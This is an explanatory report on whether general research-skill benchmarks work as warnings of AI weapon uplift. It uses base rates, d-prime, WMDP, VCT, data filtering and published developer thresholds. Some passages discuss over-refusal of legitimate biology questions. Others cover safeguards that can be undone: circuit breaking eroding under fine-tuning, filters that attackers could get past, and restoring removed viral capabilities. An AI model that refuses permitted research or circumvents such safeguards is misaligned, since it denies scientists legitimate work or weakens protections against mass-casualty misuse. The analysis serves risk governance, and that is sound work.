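# False Alarms and Base Rates When General Research Skill Is Used as a Warning of Weapon Risk

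## What is a broad research proxy, and when is its alarm false?

A broad research proxy is a measure of an AI model's general skill at scientific research that a developer or regulator uses as a warning. The worry is that a model good at research might also help someone create a weapon able to kill large numbers of people. A narrow proxy covers only the fields, tasks or steps with a known link to such weapons, for example through questions about growing dangerous viruses. Both stand in for uplift, which is much harder to measure. Uplift is how much the model raises a person's chance of making such a weapon above what search engines, textbooks and other available means already allow.

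Developers began publishing rules based on such measures in 2023. A rule usually sets a threshold, the score or judgement at which a measure counts as having raised an alarm, and commits the developer to a response, such as tighter security. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed versions by December 2024. Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the tests behind these rules were easy ones, such as whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons.

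### Why anyone would watch general research skill

A question set on a known nerve agent works because its writers know how people make the agent and where beginners go wrong. Nobody can write such a set for a weapon that hasn't been invented. But inventing a weapon takes research, which means forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, finding out why it failed and trying again. A model that is bad at all of this will not contribute much to any new weapon. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes how hard it is to predict exactly when any specific capability will arise in a broadly capable model. A general measure of research skill can be used without guessing which capability will come next.

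Inventing a weapon requires research skill, so a low score on research skill is good evidence that a model cannot help much with inventing one. A high score is only weak evidence that it can, because inventing a vaccine requires the same skill.

Karnofsky, writing as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, sketches six tripwires, or capabilities that should trigger strong precautions. Two directly concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Three concern persuasion and cyberattacks. The sixth is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. To keep the list short, he left out some candidates for which another tripwire looked like a good proxy or early warning. For example, AI that can carry out research in a wide variety of domains could pose many different risks, but he lets the AI research tripwire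 stand in for research in the other domains.

His reasons are that developers are especially likely to optimise their models for AI research, and that experiments there give quick results and need little physical presence. The skill should therefore appear in AI research before it appears elsewhere, and evaluators may find it easier to test there. He thinks these tests may deserve priority even if the feedback loop that many people fear, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, turns out to pose no risk.

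This is a sensible way to get an early signal, but laboratory work on a pathogen, unlike machine learning research, is slow and hands-on. A model could therefore become excellent at machine learning and stay mediocre at biology that takes months in the lab.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same substitution a working rule. The version in effect from July 2026 sets a threshold for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, which it considers probably suited to current systems and easier to assess. The bar is high, since either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has roughly doubled its pace for reasons that probably involve automation. The policy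 is not independent support for the sketch, because Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he led the new policy's development. He also discloses in the 2024 sketch that he is married to Anthropic's president.

*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR for developers whose models trail the leaders, offers an alarm that takes much less work to run. Its "General Capability Threshold" uses the ordinary benchmarks MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming exercises). None of these directly measures research skill. The developer sets cut-off scores somewhat below the best results of early 2024. The alarm is triggered if a model reaches any of these scores, reaches any of the separate cut-offs on a few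 hazard-related benchmarks, or has had special training on chemical or biological data. The developer then notifies its chief executive and an outside auditor and starts more intensive testing. The safeguards depend on which dangerous capabilities the model has.

The template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and sets the scores to err on the side of safety. A threshold at those scores triggers an alarm for any model as good as the leading models of early 2024, which now includes a great many models. METR can accept that because the first response to an alarm is a closer look.

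Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute, an even cruder measure, in the same way. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler concede that a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few. They want to use compute as an initial filter that triggers scrutiny, then use more precise tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

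### The vocabulary of alarms

A kitchen smoke alarm has four possible outcomes. Sounding during a fire is a hit, and staying silent during one is a miss. Sounding over burnt toast is a false alarm, and staying silent while somebody boils an egg is a correct rejection.

Suppose something in the kitchen gives off smoke or steam on 1,000 evenings, and on 10 of them the cause is a fire. The smoke alarm sounds on 9 of the 10 evenings with a fire and on 99 of the 990 without one. Five quantities describe the alarm's performance.

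| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | share of harmless cases that set off the alarm | 99 of 990, or 10% |
| Base rate | share of all cases that are dangerous, before any test | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Positive predictive value | share of alarms that are true | 9 of 108, or about 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | hit rate divided by false-alarm rate | 90% ÷ 10%, or 9 |

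People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. This alarm sounds on only one harmless evening in ten, yet eleven out of twelve times it sounds, there is no fire. The likelihood ratio connects the two figures. A ratio of 9 means that the alarm sounding multiplies the odds of a fire by nine, from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 11. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An alarm wired to the stove switch, which sounds whenever anybody cooks, would catch every cooking fire, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its sound would give no information about whether there is a fire.

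If research skill is a precondition for inventing a weapon, a test of research skill with a low enough threshold will catch nearly every model that could help invent one. The test could still have a high false-alarm rate, because a model can have research skill without being able to help invent a weapon.

Karnofsky wants skill at AI research to serve as an early warning, before research skill in other fields arrives, so the danger may not exist yet when the alarm goes off. Whether that makes the alarm false depends on how long one is prepared to wait for the danger to appear, so scoring such alarms fairly requires setting the waiting period beforehand.

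### What the alarm judges

An alarm about AI and weapons may apply to a model, a research project, a request or a person. A false alarm means something different for each of these units of screening.

For a model, danger means uplift, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the threshold where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. The alarm is false if the model scores high but brings nobody significantly closer to a weapon. That can depend on who is using the model. Carter Musheno, in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place (money, materials, trained staff) and AI adding others. A well-equipped laboratory may lack only a rung or two, while a novice lacks most of them, so the same alarm can be true for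 the laboratory and false for the novice.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on which step counts as the danger. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage physical work. An alarm set off by such a model therefore looks correct if the danger is writing a feasible protocol, but false if it is completing the laboratory work.

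A warning about a model can be a true alarm even if the model also does a great deal of good. For example, the warning is correct if the model speeds up both vaccine research and weapons research.

Harm and benefit are easier to tell apart in a research project, because a reviewer can inspect its aims, materials and methods. An alarm about a project is false if the work could not have contributed to a weapon. A stricter definition also counts the alarm as false if the work was not meant to contribute to one. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. She treats whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme as a separate question. All five cases are true alarms under the first definition, but perhaps none is under the stricter one.

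A false alarm about a request occurs when a system refuses a question from someone with a harmless purpose. The problem is severe here because *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) starts from the fact that the same answer can help an authorised professional or an attacker, and that the attacker can imitate a harmless request and a harmless history of use. If an attacker copies a researcher's words and history exactly, any filter that uses only that information must treat the two alike, so the likelihood ratio for that pair is 1 however sophisticated the filter is.

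One remedy is to check who the user is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting a model's output into risk categories and checking whether the user has the right credentials, such as an institutional affiliation. Credentials are harder to fake than a harmless-sounding question. Under this system, a false alarm means turning away a legitimate scientist, and this would probably affect independent and poorly connected scientists most.

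A research-skill proxy is used to assess models and contains no information about who is asking or why. Much of the critics' evidence concerns refused requests, including complaints about biology questions that Anthropic's model Fable 5 blocked. Those refusals are evidence against the alarm only if the alarm led the developer to install the filter that caused them.

### The objection, in two parts

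Critics of broad proxies usually make two complaints together: that general research skill cannot separate harmful capability from beneficial capability, and that an alarm built on it fires for every capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give both a careful basis. They argue that safety depends on context that a model does not have. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails. Likewise, most questions that a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could not possibly help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They say that any model can be misused, which means a test for whether misuse is possible would give the same answer for every model and could not identify the dangerous ones.

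Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about where to put defences, and it applies less strongly to warnings. In the same essay, they recommend that red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, should aim to give early warning of new things adversaries can do with the best models. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others further downstream. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation suggests that watching for new capabilities may be one of the measures that belong at the level of the model.

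A guest essay of June 2026 by an anonymous biologist, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, goes further. All technology is dual-use, the biologist writes, meaning that it serves good and bad ends alike. To say that AI makes some harm easier is therefore to say nothing special about AI. Whoever wants strong regulation carries the burden of proof, and has to show that the balance of harm and benefit is uniquely bad for this technology. Private companies build products to satisfy customers, which in the biologist's view justifies a strong presumption that the products are not dangerous enough for preemptive rules. The essay adds a claim about biology itself. Progress there waits on slow experiments with living systems, so more reasoning power does not bring sudden leaps, and society will have time to respond as dangers appear. (The post carries sponsorship from Mechanize, a company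 that builds training environments for AI laboratories and whose essays the biologist quotes in support.)

In the essay, the biologist grants that a model that suddenly became able to cure a disease might well be able to devise deadly toxins or methods of attack that nobody has seen. This is almost exactly the case for a broad proxy, but the biologist disputes that the ability to cure a disease would appear suddenly.

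The burden-of-proof argument works well against heavy restrictions but less well against light ones. We may be unable to prove that a model can help create an unknown weapon until somebody has created one. If the alarm leads only to closer testing, as in METR's template, asking for much less than proof seems reasonable. If it leads to blocked research, the biologist's standard looks fairer, and the loss is more than an annoyance. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis (2025) criticize governing by dual-use risk as reactive and want policymakers to actively promote the benefits too.

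The two complaints need separate tests, since either can be true without the other. The first is that general research skill is a poor proxy for weapon risk. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) holds that a capability threshold must "strongly correspond to the threat models of interest". If general research skill fails that standard, dangerous and harmless models will have much the same scores, and no choice of threshold will separate them. The second complaint is that the threshold is too low, so that even a good proxy sets off the alarm for every capable model. Raising the threshold can fix that, but more dangerous models will be missed. A very high threshold would also resolve the second complaint for a useless proxy, because the alarm would hardly ever go off, but the proxy still wouldn't help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

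An alarm that goes off for every capable model is not necessarily false. If all of those models gave substantial uplift, the alarm would be correct each time, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

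## Can a test tell weapon-relevant skill from general scientific skill?

How well general research skill indicates weapon risk depends on how differently dangerous and harmless models score on it. The standard measure of this difference is d-prime, which comes from the signal detection theory that David Green and John Swets set out in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). It is the average score of the dangerous models minus the average score of the harmless ones, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

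Suppose the scores of harmless and dangerous models follow bell curves of the same width, with the dangerous models' curve further up the scale. A developer who can tolerate false alarms for 5% of harmless models has to put the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the harmless average. If the dangerous average is 1 standard deviation above the harmless average (a d-prime, or d′, of 1), the threshold is still 0.645 standard deviations above the dangerous average, so the alarm catches only 26% of dangerous models. At this false-alarm rate, the hit rate is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its average.

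| d-prime | Hit rate when 5% of harmless models set off the alarm | False-alarm rate when the alarm catches 90% of dangerous models | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 78% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 26% | 61% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 64% | 24% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 91% | 4% | 0.98 |

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. Changing the threshold only moves to another point on the same curve, so improving the curve requires a better test. Swets, Robyn Dawes and John Monahan recommended this approach for diagnoses ranging from cancer to violent behaviour in *Psychological Science Can Improve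 Diagnostic Decisions* (2000).

The smoke alarm in the previous section has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives it a d-prime of about 2.6. If a test has a d-prime of 0.5, a developer who sets it to catch 90% of dangerous models will also flag 78% of harmless ones.

Calculating d-prime for a test of research skill requires a set of models reliably sorted into dangerous and harmless, and nobody has one. Researchers have instead tested the same models on general ability and hazardous knowledge, and checked how closely the scores correlate.

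### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a common test of hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, they asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is one component of it.

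In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared WMDP with general ability as part of a wider check on whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, on topics such as school mathematics, common sense and medical exams, and rescaled each benchmark's results to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark results on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination is its capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

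Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on WMDP. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The published correlations are negative because the study counted a high WMDP score as unsafe. With the sign reversed, they are 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with no particular link to weapons, had a correlation of 0.777 with the same capabilities score. Scores on WMDP's biology questions therefore tracked general ability more closely than scores on an ordinary science exam did.

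This close correlation makes general scores a better alarm for models, even though it also makes the hazardous skill and the general skill look like the same thing, as the critics complain. A false alarm requires a model that is good at science in general but poor at the hazardous part, and the closer the correlation, the fewer such models there are. If both kinds of score followed bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.875 would let the general score separate the half of the models that know more about hazards from the half that know less, with a d-prime of about 2. The correlation does weaken the case for narrow proxies, because it suggests that we learned little about those models from WMDP that we couldn't have guessed from their general scores.

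That d-prime is limited evidence because of what the tests measure. None of the 12 general benchmarks tests research, so the capabilities score measures something closer to general knowledge and reasoning. WMDP doesn't measure uplift. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

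Some of the agreement may also come from skill at taking tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained. Most of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple-choice too, so a model that is good at spotting the likely answer will do well on both WMDP and those benchmarks.

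Newer studies point in the same direction but have their own problems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models with higher capability scores made fewer errors on two tests about laboratory protocols. But there was some overlap between what the capability score and the protocol tests measured, because the capability score included most of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and one of the protocol tests is another part of LAB-Bench.

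*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examines what 32 language models produce instead of what they know. The researchers had the models generate biological sequences, including toxins, and ran the output through a series of checks. Models that produced more valid sequences also produced more that looked functionally hazardous, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was just as strong after the researchers adjusted for how often each model refused. Again, part of this may be automatic, because a sequence presumably has to be valid before it can count as hazardous. The study also measures skill at writing biological sequences, which is much narrower than research skill.

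### What the biology tests measure

If WMDP mostly tests general knowledge, a test focused on practical laboratory work might better separate weapon-relevant skill from general scientific skill. Ho and Berg (2025) compared the three public benchmarks that AI developers used most often for biological risk. Their analysis, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, was for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

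Ho and Berg think WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests tasks that a biology research assistant does, such as reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences and checking protocols. Its designers weren't trying to measure dangerous skills. For the protocol questions, they inserted errors into published protocols and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

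The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures the ability to work out why an experiment with a virus has gone wrong. Many of its questions depend on tacit knowledge that experienced virologists pick up at work and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative about real risk than either of the others.

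By June 2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench, but not VCT, were largely saturated, meaning that the leading models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between them. *LABBench2* (2026) introduced a harder version of LAB-Bench, on which the same models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the type of task. The lower scores leave room to measure differences between models again, at least for a while.

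Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a more recent comparison that can be used to check directly whether narrow biology tests rank models differently from broad ones. It gives results for 13 models whose weights anyone can download, including the company's own model, Beam. Two of the tests cover general biology, and two others cover work with viruses and with the human pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. The results for Beam and a competitor, Kimi K3, are useful to compare.

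| Test | Subject | Kimi K3 | Beam | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | routine laboratory knowledge | 59.3% | 48.5% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | advanced research problems | 47.9% | 37.9% | 14% |
| VCT, second version, text questions only | virology troubleshooting | 50.5% | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 60% | 61% | 31% |

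Kimi K3 led Beam by ten points or more on both general tests but finished slightly behind it on both pathogen-related ones. Refusals probably don't explain why Kimi K3 lost its lead. Three of these tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, but in a separate test Beam refused far more high-risk biology requests than Kimi K3 did. Chance may explain part of the change, since each test has between 96 and 200 questions, and a score near 60% on a 100-question test has a standard error of about five points. Still, the results suggest that skill with dangerous pathogens is partly distinct from skill in biology.

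The pathogen test also barely distinguished the best models. The top five scored within one percentage point of each other, and all 13 models beat the expert comparison score. An alarm threshold set at expert level would have flagged all of them, as it would on the test of routine molecular biology.

Unlike these question-and-answer tests, *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives models software tools and a multi-step task, such as splitting a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could order and reassemble. *ABC-Bench* recommends choosing tasks that match individual steps on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate how far along the path a model could get. Beam came first on the pathogen questions but eleventh of 13 on the fragment task. The fragment task used only ten sequences, which is too few to rank models confidently, but knowing about pathogens and carrying out a design task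 may be fairly separate skills even within this field.

### Why the correlation may not last

Among schoolchildren, taller children tend to know more words. Nobody concludes that height and vocabulary are inseparable, because age explains both.

Training compute could be the equivalent of age for AI models. A developer who trains a larger model on more text improves its knowledge of algebra, cookery and virology together. Among the models whose training compute Ren and colleagues could estimate, compute had a rank correlation of 0.911 with the WMDP biology score. The correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge therefore describes models whose developers had mostly trained them on everything. We can't infer from it what would happen if a developer deliberately left something out of the training data.

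The comparison with children also explains how a proxy can work well for years and then fail. Height predicts vocabulary fairly well across a whole primary school but is nearly useless among adults. Similarly, the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over a hundred billion. Almost any two abilities will correlate across such a wide range.

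In the earlier bell-curve example, d-prime was about 2. If we keep only a group of models whose general scores are a quarter as spread out, and leave everything else that affects hazardous knowledge as it was, the correlation between general scores and hazardous knowledge drops from 0.88 to about 0.43. The d-prime between the more and less hazardous halves of this group drops to about 0.7, so at a 5% false-alarm rate the test catches about 18% of the dangerous models instead of 64%. Only the choice of models has changed. D-prime depends on both the test and the models being tested, so a figure from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

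Saturation makes the problem worse because when every model gets 95% of the questions right, the remaining differences come largely from ambiguous questions and luck. A broad proxy could then still confirm the already known gap between frontier and weak models, but it could not show which frontier model is more dangerous. A harder test would restore some of the spread, but this would help only if the models' research skills still differed and those differences were still relevant to weapons.

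A high average score also calls for caution because it can hide a weakness at a step that an attacker needs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones.

### Taking hazardous knowledge out

The most direct way to test whether a model can have one skill without the other is to remove one and measure the other. O'Brien and colleagues did this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of keywords from papers related to biological threats and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the keywords. Their stronger filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder filter checked flagged documents in the last stage of training with a second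 model and put the harmless ones back.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP that hides the alternative answers, so that a model can't pick the one that looks most likely. They kept their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. It was also hard to teach them the missing material. After further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) of threat-related papers, they were still more resistant to learning it than models that had received other protections.

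Li and colleagues had earlier achieved a similar separation through "unlearning", which alters a finished model to remove its hazardous knowledge. It lowered WMDP scores and left general scores mostly intact. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower score doesn't show that the capability is gone. O'Brien and colleagues' tests of circuit breaking, a related technique that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, support that caution. Its effect wore off quickly when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the effect of filtering lasted through the same training.

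A broad proxy gives a false alarm on a filtered model, because the model's general scores are normal but its hazardous knowledge is missing. The critics are right that such models are possible. But the separation between general skill and hazardous knowledge has limits, and they matter for the kind of danger a broad proxy is supposed to catch.

The general scores in this experiment measured knowledge and common sense, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't do much research. The experiment shows that a model can lack facts about pathogens and still know history and physics. It is much harder to tell whether a model could be excellent at biology research and hopeless at weapons research. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered threat-related questions well. An alarm based on general scores could therefore be false when such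 a model works from memory and true when the model has a search tool, though O'Brien and colleagues add that a person could use the search tool without the model. A filter also needs a list of what to remove, and no such list exists for a weapon that nobody has invented.

Later work on removing knowledge from models bears on how cleanly weapon-relevant skill can be separated from general scientific skill. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Dropping only the biology articles left some biology behind in other articles, while a stricter filter also threw out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper got better results by steering the biology into a dedicated part of the model, which could then be removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters smaller pieces of text, because unwanted passages often sit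 inside otherwise harmless documents and dropping whole documents wastes good text.

Filtering doesn't seem to become less effective as models get larger, at least so far. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, though, which is tiny by current standards.

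### Biological design tools

Filtering produces models with general skill and little hazardous knowledge. Biological design tools can have hazardous knowledge but little general skill. They are trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. They can't propose a hypothesis or plan an experiment, and most can't answer a question in English. They would score close to zero on a test of general research skill, if they could take it at all, so the test would give no warning.

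According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, an earlier index by the policy research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 leading AI biological tools for their potential for misuse. It put 13 in its "Red" category of highest concern, including several that could do things like predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case review. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the tools as a different threat surface from language models. A test of general research skill could miss these tools, and raising or lowering its threshold wouldn't help.

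The index rates what a tool could contribute, which differs from uplift because operating one of these tools usually takes real expertise. A "Red" tool may contribute nothing in the hands of a novice. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could supply the missing expertise. The researchers gave seven models access to software and web search, and asked them to choose suitable tools for various jobs and then to run two of them, EVEscape and ESM3. EVEscape predicts which viral variants will escape the immune system, and ESM3 designs proteins.

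Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The models could operate both tools, but most did so inconsistently. Leading commercial models often refused or were stopped by a content filter, particularly when the task involved viral proteins. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect a safeguard that somebody may later get around, rather than a lack of skill.

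When the models failed to operate a tool, it was often because they made mistakes in handling data or working without supervision. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. General skill may matter more here than knowledge of biology, because a model that gets better at running unfamiliar software and noticing its own errors should also get better at running a hazardous design tool. A broad proxy that leaves out the tool might therefore still detect the growing danger from the agent that operates it.

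General skill could also undo some of the precautions toolmakers have taken. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data, and the developers of the open version of ESM3 left out many viral proteins. Further training on the missing genomes can restore some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that advanced AI systems may help users restore such abilities, or approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. Testing only the design tool, or only the language model's knowledge of viruses, would miss that risk.

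## Have these alarms gone off for every capable model?

Some alarms have gone off for nearly every capable model, while others have not gone off for some of the strongest. How high the threshold is set explains this difference better than how broad the measure is. The table lists the main alarms that regulators, developers and researchers have applied since 2023.

| Alarm | Kind | Did it go off? |
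|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations of training compute | broad | yes, for more than 30 models by June 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2024: software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours | broad | yes, probably during 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2025: automating entry-level AI research | broad | no for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but hard to rule out |
| Anthropic: help with known weapons (ASL-3 safeguards) | weapon-specific | in May 2025, yes for Claude Opus 4 and no for Claude Sonnet 4 |
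| OpenAI: "High" biological and chemical capability | weapon-specific | yes for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and for later flagship models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025: hazardous biological knowledge | weapon-specific | yes for 16 of 18 models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025: fixing laboratory protocols | ordinary biology | no for all 18 models |
| Anthropic, 2026: help with novel weapons (CB-2) | weapon-specific | no for Claude Mythos 5 in June or Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
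| Reflection AI, 2026: biological risk above "Limited" | weapon-specific, relative to other open models | no for Beam |

### The broad alarms

The EU's compute threshold is fixed, so more new models exceed it each year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model known to exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*, 2025).

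Anthropic's software checkpoint measures the work a model can do instead of computing power. The October 2024 version of its policy (Anthropic, 2024) set out to watch for a model that could do a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software engineering tasks on its own. Such a model might be on its way to automating AI research, which Anthropic also treats as a possible early warning for other fields.

The checkpoint replaced a stricter rule. Under the 2023 version of the policy, a similar degree of autonomy would have triggered ASL-3, a package of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model by most attackers. Anthropic later decided that the level of autonomy in the 2023 version did not call for ASL-3, and it withdrew this broad trigger because it expected a false alarm.

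Anthropic's published history of the policy doesn't say when the checkpoint was passed, but tests by METR suggest it was in 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed half of those that take a little over five hours. Succeeding half the time is a loose reading of "able to", and a stricter reading would put the date later.

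Anthropic had planned to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would then specify further safeguards, look for additional risks and test for the full AI research threshold. It had already switched on ASL-3 in May 2025 because of weapon risk. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

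So the broad alarm led to security work, more testing and published reports. None of these stops a biologist from getting an answer.

### The weapon-specific alarms

Anthropic's 2024 weapon threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as having passed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

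Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give that much help, but it had not established that it could. The decision was based partly on trials in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, stayed under the older safeguards, so the alarm did distinguish between two capable models from the same company.

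Unlike the software checkpoint, this alarm required safeguards on what users could get from the model. Anthropic's filters for biology questions began with a weapon-specific alarm, so their refusals are weaker evidence against broad alarms.

OpenAI reached a similar point two months later. Its "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological or chemical harm. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this but treated the model as "High" as a precaution, and it has given its later flagship models the same designation. It did not give that designation to gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, and judged that even this version fell short of "High".

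Both companies' alarms mean that they can't rule out danger, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is dangerous. A company can therefore apply its rule correctly and still raise an alarm about a model that turns out not to be dangerous.

The alarm that comes closest to the critics' description is in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The researchers drew "yellow lines", or early-warning thresholds, and recommended stronger safeguards for models that cross them. Their line for hazardous biological knowledge uses the average of four numbers:

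- the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong
- the share of questions about toxic proteins that it gets wrong
- its refusal rate on openly harmful questions
- its refusal rate on more sophisticated harmful requests

A model crosses the line if its average is below 55%, and 16 of the 18 models did so in the published results. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4, which refused most harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B, which refused many of them and was also poor at recognising toxic proteins.

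This alarm is hard to interpret because its formula combines what a model knows with what its developer has taught it to withhold. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly and refused every harmful request would average 50% and set off the alarm. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, averaged 35% mainly because it refused only 13% of the sophisticated requests. With the same knowledge, it would have narrowly avoided the alarm if it had refused 80% of both sets of requests.

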